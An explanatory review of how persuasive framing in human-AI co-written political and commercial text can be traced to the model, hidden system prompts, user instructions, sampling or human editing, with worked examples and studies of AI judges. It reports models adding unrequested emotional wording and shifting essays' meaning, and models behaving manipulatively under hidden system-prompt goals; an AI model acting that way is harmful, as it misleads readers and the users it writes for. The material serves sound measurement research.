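# Attributing persuasive framing in human-AI co-written text to the model or to the prompt

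## Where persuasive framing can enter a co-written text

Many people write political and commercial text with an AI language model. They give the model instructions and material, then edit the draft it returns or send it unchanged. The text sometimes contains persuasive framing, which is wording or a choice of content that pushes readers towards a view or an action. This framing may come from the model, from the instructions and material, or from the person who left it in, and the finished text rarely shows which.

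In a hypothetical case, a campaign worker asks an AI tool for a fundraising email about the closure of a local hospital. A colleague fixes the donation link in the draft, and the email goes out to forty thousand supporters. Its third paragraph warns that families "will die waiting". When a local reporter asks where the phrase came from, nobody in the office remembers asking for it.

### Exaggeration, fear appeals and slant

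Exaggeration is stating something as larger, more certain or more general than the writer's material supports. If the campaign's notes record only that the drive to the nearest emergency room will grow from ten minutes to thirty-five, "will die" is an exaggeration. It may not be one if the notes also include a doctor's estimate of extra deaths, so a reader who has only the email cannot tell whether it exaggerates.

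Researchers who study scientific writing have found the same dependence on context. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, describe earlier efforts to find exaggeration by comparing a source with its retelling, as when "might cause cancer" becomes "causes cancer". They study hype, the promotional language scientists use about their research. Three annotators judged 550 sentences from grant applications and at first disagreed about 119 of them. Even "revolutionary" can be a plain description, they note, as when it describes penicillin.

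A fear appeal is a passage that urges a view or an action by stressing a threat. In *From Emotion to Expression*, Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026) review how several disciplines treat fear. In communication research, a fear appeal conveys how severe a threat is and how exposed the reader is to it, and may add what the reader can do about it. Health campaigns and advertisers often use such appeals, and communication researchers do not regard them as manipulative if the author takes care and includes helpful information. The hospital email has a severe threat (death), an exposed group (families) and something to do (donate), though a donation may not shorten anyone's wait.

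Slant is a consistent lean towards one side of a contested issue. It can come entirely from what the writer leaves out. An email about a hospital could contain only true sentences and still be slanted because it leaves out that the hospital has lost most of its surgeons. Most people expect some slant in a fundraising email but would object to the same lean in an official voter guide.

None of these labels settles whether the email manipulates anyone. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divide it by method. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the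 facts. On this view, a fear appeal can be either rational persuasion or manipulation. If "will die waiting" appears next to a sourced estimate of deaths, the reader has something to check. Without any support, the phrase works only by alarming the reader.

Their definition also makes manipulation deliberate, so it is hard to apply to a phrase nobody remembers requesting. An unsupported threat misinforms readers whether or not anyone meant it to. "Persuasive framing" is the more useful term for a text of unknown origin because it describes the wording and how it pushes the reader, without assuming intent.

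### From prompt to text

A language model is a program that computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in any given text. To produce an email, the software gives the model a prompt, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the email is complete. The prompt is everything the model receives for the request: the user's instruction, any notes or draft, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the writing tool.

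If *c* is the prompt and *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ are the words of the email in order, the probability of the whole email is

P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Training determines the function P, the operator and the user together supply the prompt *c*, and the words are drawn at random from the resulting probabilities. Each probability depends on the whole prompt, and the output does not show which part of the prompt made "die" a likely word.

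**Training.** Developers first train a model to predict an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. They then adjust it to produce more responses that people rate highly, often using a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict those ratings. Dramatic wording could come from either stage. If fundraising appeals in the collection often threaten disaster, the model is likely to do the same when it writes one. The model will also tend to write vividly if raters prefer vivid drafts.

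A model's default is what it tends to write when the prompt does not ask for a particular framing. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) gives evidence that models have recognisable defaults in commercial writing. Madler, who works at the company Sitefire, collected 2,250 company blog posts from before the release of ChatGPT, had a brief inferred from each, and gave every brief to five models. A classifier then compared the posts by structure alone, such as the order of the points and the kind of evidence, with features of writing style removed. It scored 97 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, when separating human posts from AI posts. It also identified the correct source, the human or one of the five models, for 68.6 percent of posts, where guessing would give 16.7 percent. All five models worked from identical briefs, so consistent differences between them must come from the models.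 The experiment did not measure exaggeration, so it leaves open whether any of the five would write "will die waiting".

Defaults can also pass from one generation of models to the next. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Developers train new models on web text, so older models increasingly shape the style of newer ones.

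Persuasive framing can enter through the system prompt, which the operator (the company that builds a writing tool on a model) usually hides from the user. A fundraising tool might carry a standing instruction to "write with urgency and stress what the reader stands to lose", which the user would neither have written nor read. In experiments with chat rather than co-writing, Akbulut and colleagues compared two conditions that differed only in their system prompts. Both prompts gave the model a hidden goal, but only one told it to pursue that goal with specific manipulative cues. The model did produce manipulative behaviour when prompted to.

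In AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, 31 percent of respondents reported using custom-built AI tools or automated workflows tailored to their work. For some of them, the operator who wrote the standing instructions may be a colleague in the same office rather than an outside software firm.

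Persuasive framing can enter through **the user's instruction**. The worker may have typed "make it urgent", which asks for pressure but not for a death. A donation deadline or the date of a council vote could also have conveyed urgency. If the model turned the instruction into a mortal threat, the instruction and the model's habits produced the phrase together, and a different model might have written something milder. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the instruction depends on the model that receives it.

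The phrase may have come from **the user's notes or draft**. For example, the notes might have quoted a nurse saying "people are going to die waiting for an ambulance", and the model might have turned that one person's fear into the campaign's own prediction. In that case the phrase came from the prompt, even though nobody asked for it.

Writers give models very different amounts of material. In the experiment on political opinion writing in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the model received a rating of the writer's agreement from 0 to 100, the writer's bullet points, or a full paragraph. Given only a rating, the model has to supply every reason itself. Politicians' offices work across a similar range. *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (New York Focus, 2026) reports that Adrienne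 Adams's team used AI to compile and summarise her public comments and interview transcripts for an article on child care. A state assembly member's office used it to cut more than 800 words from a piece that was too long for print. A strong phrase in the child-care article could well be Adams's own. Cutting carries a different risk, because a claim sounds more certain without its qualifying clause.

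**Sampling.** The software normally picks each next word at random, roughly in proportion to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can yield different texts. After "families will", a model might give "face" a probability of 40 percent and "die" 3 percent. Most drafts would then use milder wording than "die", but in the few that use it, "waiting" becomes a natural next word. Batalo and colleagues used models to classify sentences as hype, and allowed for this randomness by putting each question to the model five times and taking the majority answer.

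A campaign worker looking for a good line may generate many drafts and keep the most striking. If a phrase turns up in 3 percent of drafts, the chance that at least one of twenty drafts contains it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. By selecting for striking phrases, the worker makes this one far more likely to reach the public than the model's average output would suggest.

**The decision to keep it.** Someone has to let the phrase through, and that person may have liked it or skimmed past it. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time. Where several people share a text, each may assume that somebody else wrote the alarming line or checked it. New York Focus found that five officials did not know whether AI had played a part in their articles, because so many people had a hand in the writing. According to her spokesperson,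 State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's office had not used AI on her article about data centres, but one of several outside contributors had.

### How much political and commercial writing involves AI

Surveys of professionals give the highest figures. In the AAPC survey, 57 percent of political consultants used AI for work at least daily in March 2026, up from 34 percent a year earlier, and 83 percent used it at least weekly, up from 59 percent. Much of this is internal work such as summarising research. In a smaller online survey of 68 campaign professionals, reported in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59 percent used AI to draft copy, 33 percent had no AI policy, and only 12 percent always told voters when they had used AI in something voters would see. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, in the newsletter anchorchange, reports that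 71 percent of the Republicans in the same survey drafted emails, fundraising copy and speeches with AI. The smaller survey's percentages are rough because it had so few respondents.

Studies that run published text through AI detectors find less AI writing. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, gathered material from American candidates' campaigns between 2023 and 2025. Their detector flagged 7.5 percent of website samples, 8.2 percent of posts on X and 3.7 percent of emails as wholly or partly AI-written. They found one website that disclosed its use of AI.

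The gap exists partly because most of that material predates the 2026 surveys. Detectors can also miss text that AI only edited, and many campaign tools never produce public text. The detectors flagged no content from about half of the 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools. Gueorguieva and colleagues add that candidates may not know what their own contractors use, which would make even an honest denial unreliable.

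The share of opinion articles found to contain AI text depends heavily on whose writing is sampled. New York Focus ran 54 articles by New York elected officials from the summer of 2026 through an AI detector, which found AI text in 28. In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) used the same detector on 310 guest columns in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. It rated 10 as at least 80 percent AI and another 40 as partly AI.

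Commercial text probably contains more AI text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, attributed up to 24 percent of the text in corporate press releases to language models by late 2024, and nearly 14 percent in United Nations press releases. They thought growth had levelled off, but it has since sped up across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimated an increase of 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the previous two years. By August 2026 they found AI text on 29.5 percent of .com pages and 5.8 percent of .gov pages.

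All the detector figures measure AI involvement, not the source of a framing. If a detector flagged the hospital email, the framing could still have entered by any of the routes, including the one in which a nurse coined the phrase and the model copied it.

### Tendency, cause and responsibility

Arguments about a phrase like "will die waiting" tend to mix three questions: how the model behaves on average, what happened when this particular text was written, and who is to blame.

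The model's tendency is a pattern across many texts, so to measure it, a researcher would have the model write the hospital email hundreds of times, with and without a request for urgency, and count how often a threat of death appears.

Identifying what caused the framing in one email means asking whether the phrase would still have appeared without the word "urgent", with different notes, or on another random draw. Averages over many drafts help answer this but cannot settle it. Suppose a threat of death appears in 3 of every 100 drafts when the prompt is neutral and in 40 of every 100 when the user asks for urgency. The request clearly makes the threat more likely, but if the notes included the nurse's remark, the phrase might have appeared in this email without the request.

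People confuse a model's general behavior with what it did in one text. A company may answer a complaint about one text by citing its model's good average, and a critic may post one alarming draft as proof of how the model usually behaves.

Responsibility depends on what each person knew, could have prevented and had a duty to check, so a complete account of the causes would not settle who is responsible. The campaign may be responsible for an email it sent to forty thousand people even though the model's default alone produced the phrase.

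## Measuring the model's and the prompt's effects across many texts

A researcher who has one model write the hospital email hundreds of times learns how often that model's emails threaten death, but not whether another model's would do the same. To separate the model's effect from the prompt's, the researcher needs a crossed experiment, in which several models each receive the same set of prompts. The researcher generates many texts for each pair of model and prompt and counts how many contain the framing.

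### A worked example

Suppose models A and B write the hospital email from the same notes. One prompt asks only for a fundraising email, and the other adds "make it urgent". The table gives invented rates of fear appeals.

| | Neutral prompt | "Make it urgent" | Effect of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 60% | +50 points |
| Model B | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| B minus A | +20 points | +10 points | −10 points (interaction) |

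Asking for urgency raises model A's rate of fear appeals by 50 points and model B's by 40. The 10-point difference between these effects is the interaction between model and prompt. Model B uses more fear appeals than A under both prompts, but its lead shrinks from 20 points without the request to 10 with it.

With these numbers, the model's share of the effect depends on whether the researcher changes the model or the prompt first. Going from model A with the neutral prompt to model B with the urgent one raises the rate by 60 points. If the researcher switches models first, the switch accounts for 20 of those points, or a third. If the researcher adds the urgent request first, the switch accounts for 10, or a sixth. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives a quarter, but that is only a convention for dividing an effect that the two causes produce together.

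The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The request raises A's rate slightly more than B's in percentage points (50 against 40), but much more as a ratio (six times against about 2.3). Publishing all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

Suppose also that people writing without AI use fear appeals in 5 percent of such emails. Under the neutral prompt, A exceeds that baseline by 5 points and B by 25. That baseline is a poor one for the urgent emails, because nobody asked those people to sound urgent. If people told to "make it urgent" used fear appeals in 45 percent of their emails, A would exceed them by only 15 points, and most of its fear appeals would reflect an effect the instruction also has on human writers.

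Small experiments can easily miss an interaction of this size. With 100 texts for each pair, the 95 percent margin of error on the interaction is about 17 points, so a true interaction of 10 points could go undetected. With 1,000 texts for each pair, the margin falls to about 5 points.

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on whole articles that models wrote without a human co-writer. They gave three older models thesis statements from news articles, with either a propaganda or a non-propaganda prompt. A classifier then labelled each generated article.

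| Share labelled propaganda | Non-propaganda prompt | Propaganda prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 99% | +99 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.4% | 77% | +62.6 points |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24.5% | 99% | +74.5 points |

The prompt had a far larger effect than the choice of model, as expected when the instruction names what the classifier looks for. GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 look identical under the propaganda prompt but differ by 24.5 points under the other prompt. The propaganda prompt pushes every model in the table close to 100 percent, which hides differences in their defaults. The table also omits four models that refused the propaganda prompt, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

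Changing one word at a time gives a more precise test of an instruction. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses pairs of requests that are identical except for one word, such as requests for a message asking a "female" or a "male" coworker to swap lunch shifts. It covers 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, so that no single topic decides the result. The same method would work for "urgent" if the notes stayed the same. It would still measure an average effect, not the probability that a particular email would have lacked its threat without the request (the probability of necessity).

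### What a share of variance means

A table with twelve models and ten prompts has 120 cells, so researchers often summarise it with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. The method treats each text's score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + sampling

It then estimates how much of the total spread each part contributes.

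In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the model's and the prompt's effects on responses to a standard creativity test. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times on each of 10 versions of the prompt, for a total of 12,000 responses. Software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

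| Share of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The interaction between model and prompt accounted for another 12.07 percent of the variance in originality and, by subtraction, about 11 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. The interaction was easy to see with a prompt that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve models under that prompt and as low as eleventh under others, while Llama 3.3 70B barely improved when given the same prompt.

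The prompt's share of about 36 percent cannot be applied to persuasive framing in a fundraising email, because the study measured neither persuasion nor co-writing, and nobody gave the models a campaign's notes. The shares also depend on the prompts the researchers chose. The prompt mattered little for the number of ideas partly because no version asked for more or fewer. Four of the ten versions made only small changes, such as adding typing errors, and scored much like the original. Replacing those four with versions that changed the instructions more would probably have raised the prompt's share.

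How much of the variance comes from sampling also depends on how the text is scored. Haase and colleagues averaged originality over all the ideas in a response, about 48 on average, which evens out much of the chance variation in individual ideas. Scoring an email on whether it contains a threat of death involves no such averaging, so sampling is likely to account for more of the variance.

In the invented example, the shares of variance depend heavily on which prompts are compared. If each email is scored 1 when it contains a fear appeal and 0 when it does not, with equal numbers of emails in all four cells, the prompt explains about 21 percent of the variance, the model 2 percent and sampling 77 percent, with almost nothing left for the interaction. If "keep it short" replaced "make it urgent", fear appeals might appear in 15 percent of A's emails and 35 percent of B's. The model's share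 would then rise from one-ninth of the prompt's share to sixteen times the prompt's share, although neither model had changed.

These studies also use "model" broadly. Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so their model effect combines training with the company's choices about sampling and any hidden instructions. That may be the right comparison for a campaign choosing between two products, but it cannot show whether training alone produced the difference.

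### Choosing a human baseline

If both models in the worked example used fear appeals in 30 percent of neutral emails, the difference between them would be zero, even though both would exceed the human rate by 25 points. Comparing models cannot detect a tendency they share. Shared tendencies are plausible because developers train on similar text and because the results for three models were very similar in a co-writing experiment.

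*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the meaning of 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also used the same promotional phrases, "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that that evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers hardly resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs still passed the original study's main similarity threshold of 0.8. Much of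 the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained, because the original same-request pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often.

Neither team collected human answers. Copywriters describing the same phone case might also use "elevate", in which case the models are following a convention of the genre. Threats of death in fundraising emails may also be a convention of their genre.

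The choice of human writers can even reverse the result. In everyday chats rather than co-writing, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that people relied more on emotion and social pressure, while models relied more on logic and evidence. Jose and colleagues compared articles and found that, in propaganda, GPT-4o used fear appeals about four times as often as human authors did, and Mistral Small 3 about twice as often. All three models also exaggerated or played things down more than people did in propaganda, but less than people did in ordinary articles. A claim that AI exaggerates more than humans do is therefore incomplete unless it includes the kind of text and the instruction.

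For the hospital email, a fair baseline would be emails from campaign writers given the same notes and instruction as the model. Comparing each writer's own work with and without AI would be better still, because some people write more dramatically than others. Existing fundraising emails are easier to collect, but their writers had different facts, and recent ones may already contain AI text. Madler's blog posts don't have that second problem, because they all predate ChatGPT.

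### No prompt is perfectly neutral

The prompt "Write a fundraising email about the hospital closure" contains no request for fear, but fundraising emails often use it. "Tell supporters about the hospital closure" would probably produce fewer threats. Both are reasonable neutral prompts, and the same model could have a different default with each.

A prompt's tone can change a model's answers even when the task stays the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested 12 models on ten survey questions about values and placed the answers on a map that researchers use to compare countries. The system prompt had a standard, friendly or combative tone, with ten wordings of each. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

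They also compared the noise from sampling and rewording with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 percent). In those cases, an apparent difference between two models could easily come from the wording of the prompt. These results are for survey answers, though, and may not hold for co-written emails. Haase and colleagues found that minor rewordings had little effect on originality. The effect of wording seems to depend on the task, so researchers have to measure it directly for fear appeals.

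The topic can also distort a result. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, most models answered a request for a metaphor about time with a river. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed a list of twelve topics before collecting any data, and found that metaphors about time were among the least varied. Using only a hospital closure could mislead in the same way, because death is a natural subject there. An experiment that also included library closures and parking charges would better show how often a model appeals to fear.

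A researcher could treat prompts as a sample by collecting several dozen requests that real campaign workers have typed, removing any explicit call for urgency, and running them all on every model. If B exceeds A by 20 points on average but scores lower than A on a third of the requests, "B is more alarmist" is true only of that mix of requests. Choosing the prompts before seeing any results also stops the researcher from picking the ones that make a model look worst.

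### When another AI does the counting

Every rate so far assumes that someone can tell which emails contain a fear appeal. With thousands of texts to label, researchers often give the job to a trained classifier or to another language model, known as an AI judge. Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of real fear appeals that it catches, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the resulting error as a formula:

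observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent would turn Model A's true rates of 10 and 60 percent into measured rates of 17 and 52 percent, shrinking the measured effect of the request from 50 points to 35. The human baseline would rise from 5 percent to 13.5 percent. When real fear appeals are rare, false alarms outnumber missed fear appeals, so low rates, including most human baselines, look too high.

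*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a remedy. People label some of the same texts as the judge, researchers estimate its sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and they then reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A's neutral emails, this gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.70, or 10 percent, as it should. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors.

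The correction can also fail when the judge's error rates differ between writers. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 80 percent on all emails, but its specificity is 95 percent on model A's emails and 85 percent on human ones, perhaps because people describe real dangers more bluntly. If 10 percent of model A's emails and 5 percent of human ones actually use fear appeals, the judge will flag 12.5 percent of model A's and about 18 percent of the human ones. People now appear to use more fear appeals than the model, and applying one shared correction to both figures would widen the false gap. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, where AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions and the correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Checking the judge separately on each model and on the human texts guards against this but requires more human labels.

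Such mistakes are likely with fear appeals. The classifier that Jose and colleagues trained to find them also flagged factual reporting, such as a sentence about people wondering when the next major earthquake would strike. In the hospital email, a longer drive to the emergency room is both alarming and true. A model could therefore receive a higher fear score just for including more of the campaign's facts. Exaggeration is even harder to detect, because the judge would also need the campaign's notes.

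Akbulut and colleagues tested an AI judge on eight manipulative cues in chat, including appeals to fear. It was right on 94.8 percent of clear examples that experts had labelled, but matched human labels on only 57.3 percent of a harder set of mostly borderline cases. The human labels were also unreliable. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below zero. The correction formula assumes that the human labels are true, so it helps little where people disagree about what counts as a fear appeal.

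Using a different AI judge can change the result as much as any factor under study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a safety test scored by three AI judges. The choice of judge contributed 43.8 percent of the variance in the estimated average score, and the judges' differing reactions to particular items contributed another 16.7 percent. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5 percent. Generating more texts narrows the reported margin of error without removing the error that comes from relying on one judge, so a wrong answer can look more certain. For the safety test, Messing projected that using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost.

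Judges can also read the same passage and disagree about what it means. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 conference calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. The models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. OpenAI's model gave one call a political-risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen gave it zero, though both mentioned the managers' discussion of import tariffs in their explanations. Two judges could similarly disagree about whether a mention of a thirty-five-minute drive to an emergency room is a threat or a statement of fact.

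A stricter definition may not settle such cases. When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced a general question about how specific the managers' answers were with an explicit counting rule, the models agreed less on that measure than on any other. The models' confidence ratings did not show which scores were reliable either.

Averaging the seven models' scores helped more with ranking the calls than with scoring them. The average met a common reliability standard for rankings on ten of thirteen measures, but for the scores themselves on only five. If the same is true of fear appeals, researchers who average several judges can be more confident in ranking B above A for how often it uses them than in estimating that B uses them in 30 percent of its emails.

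## What models add without being asked

Language models add persuasive framing that the prompt never requested. They add emotional words when revising essays, broaden claims when summarising research, and supply reasons and encouragement when chatting. Much of this evidence comes from tasks other than co-writing, and little of it concerns fear appeals, so it is more useful for judging whether a model would exaggerate the effects of the hospital closure than whether it would predict deaths.

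### Revising essays that people wrote

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied co-writing in two ways. They first asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 used it lightly or only for information and advice, while the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

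The heavy users' essays took a neutral position 68.9 percent more often than the unaided ones, according to an AI judge. They also contained half as many pronouns and cited statistics and expert opinion more often. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied as the unaided writers.

A neutral essay has no slant, but it can still misrepresent a writer who holds a view. The 68.9 percent figure is also weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion about money may have been the most likely to have the model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would avoid this problem, although light users would dilute any effect.

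The second experiment took that choice away from the writers. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft and the student had then revised it, so the researchers knew how each student responded to the comments without AI. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Each model made five kinds of edit: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion.

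Abdulhai and colleagues measured emotional wording by counting words that a standard dictionary links to particular emotions. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each emotion by less than 5 percent. In general revisions, the models used 37 to 54 percent more positive words, 17 to 53 percent more words linked to trust, and 24 to 38 percent more negative words. The paper's introduction says that the models roughly doubled both positive and negative wording, which overstates these figures. The changes were even larger when the models did not have the expert's comments, perhaps because the prompt then left more for the model to fill in.

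None of the prompts asked for more emotion, so this looks like a model default. It isn't necessarily a fear appeal, because word counts ignore context. "Death", for example, adds to the negative total whether an essay warns of deaths or promises to prevent them.

The models also changed what the essays meant, and in similar ways. Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. All three models moved the essays further and in a common direction, GPT-5-mini the most and Claude Haiku the least. The researchers read examples and concluded that the essays had moved towards support for self-driving cars. They did not count how many essays changed sides, so the evidence that the models favoured self-driving cars is weaker than the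 evidence that they changed the essays' meaning in a similar way.

### What happened when the request was only for grammar

The paper's most surprising claim is that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In one example, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps", which made the sentence slightly more certain than the student's.

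However, much of this effect may come from the prompt. In the main tests, the prompt combined the instruction to revise for grammar with the expert's comments on claims, evidence, reasoning and wording. A model that changes the argument when given such comments is acting on part of its prompt. When the researchers ran the grammar edits without the comments, the essays barely changed. On one measure of distance, Gemini's average shift was 0.012 without the comments and 0.033 with them, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.013 without and 0.042 with.

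The "minimal" edits also changed much of the vocabulary. The prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which encourages new wording throughout. The researchers scored changes in vocabulary from 0 (the same words, used equally often) to 1 (no words in common). The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.48 for general revisions and 0.57 for "minimal" ones.

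These models therefore had strong defaults when the prompt allowed rewriting, and much weaker ones when it allowed only grammar fixes. A campaign worker who requests a grammar check on a finished email is probably much less likely to find a new threat of death in it than one who requests a better version.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2026. They selected papers that each had one review a detector classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-written. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, a gap of 0.3 points (the study's abstract gives a full point). The paper's quality cannot explain the gap, because each pair of reviews was of the same paper. The reviewers' instructions might explain it, because a reviewer who had already decided to be generous could have told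 the model so.

### Whether polishing preserves the meaning

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found more reassuring evidence that models largely preserve a text's content when they rewrite it. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite texts including Reddit stories, research abstracts and speeches from Congress. The twelve prompts were neutral requests, such as to rephrase a text or make it clearer. The researchers used embeddings to compare each rewrite with its original, and 87 percent of the similarity scores were above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Four of them also rated the similarity of 20 pairs of Reddit texts, averaging 2.97 out of 3.

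The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Sourati and colleagues measured how close a rewrite stayed to its original. Abdulhai and colleagues measured whether a model changed an essay more than the writer did when revising it, and whether the model shifted different essays in the same direction. A rewrite can score 0.96 for similarity to its original and still differ from it more than the writer's own revision would. Each rewrite in a large set can also look faithful to its original even if all of them shift slightly in the same direction.

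The prompts also differed. Sourati and colleagues told the model in several prompts to preserve the meaning, and they never supplied comments on the argument or asked for extra material. The closest match in the other experiment is the grammar edit without the expert's comments, which also left the meaning almost intact.

Neither measure is well suited to finding exaggeration. "Families may die waiting" and "families will die waiting" differ by one word, and their embeddings would probably be very close, but only the second presents the deaths as certain.

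Sourati and colleagues also found changes in the rewrites despite the high similarity scores. They trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from the original texts, then ran them on the rewrites. The classifiers predicted strong moral concerns and low empathy more often than on the originals, and more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. The variation in writing complexity between authors also fell by 21 to 50 percent. Polishing can evidently preserve a text's content while changing how it comes across, although a classifier's predictions only roughly approximate readers' impressions.

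### Persuasive techniques in everyday chat

*Spontaneous Persuasion* contrasts logical persuasion by models with more emotional persuasion by people, based on 6,000 conversations that Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra simulated from 40 Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. One model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 played the assistant, with minimal instructions in some conversations and an instruction to persuade in others. An AI judge then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

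With no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeals were the most common, in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing (stressing the good or bad side of the facts) in 34.3 percent. We can infer little from the total alone, because the list of techniques includes giving reasons, citing evidence and offering encouragement, and almost any helpful answer would do at least one of these. Much of what the judge found would count as rational persuasion. The researchers caution that a reply containing a technique may not persuade anyone.

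The comparison with people is more useful. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4 percent contained a technique and only 22.6 percent a logical appeal. Appeals to negative emotion were 10.3 percentage points more common in the comments than in the models' replies, and only the comments contained threats. The models' higher total may be partly due to their longer replies, which have more room for at least one technique. But length doesn't explain well why the models appealed to negative emotion less often, since longer replies should contain more of these appeals.

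The mix of techniques varied greatly with the topic but little with the user's style. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion more than the other models did, and GPT-5 used more framing. When the models were prompted to persuade, framing rose by 18.4 points and invitations to reflect nearly disappeared.

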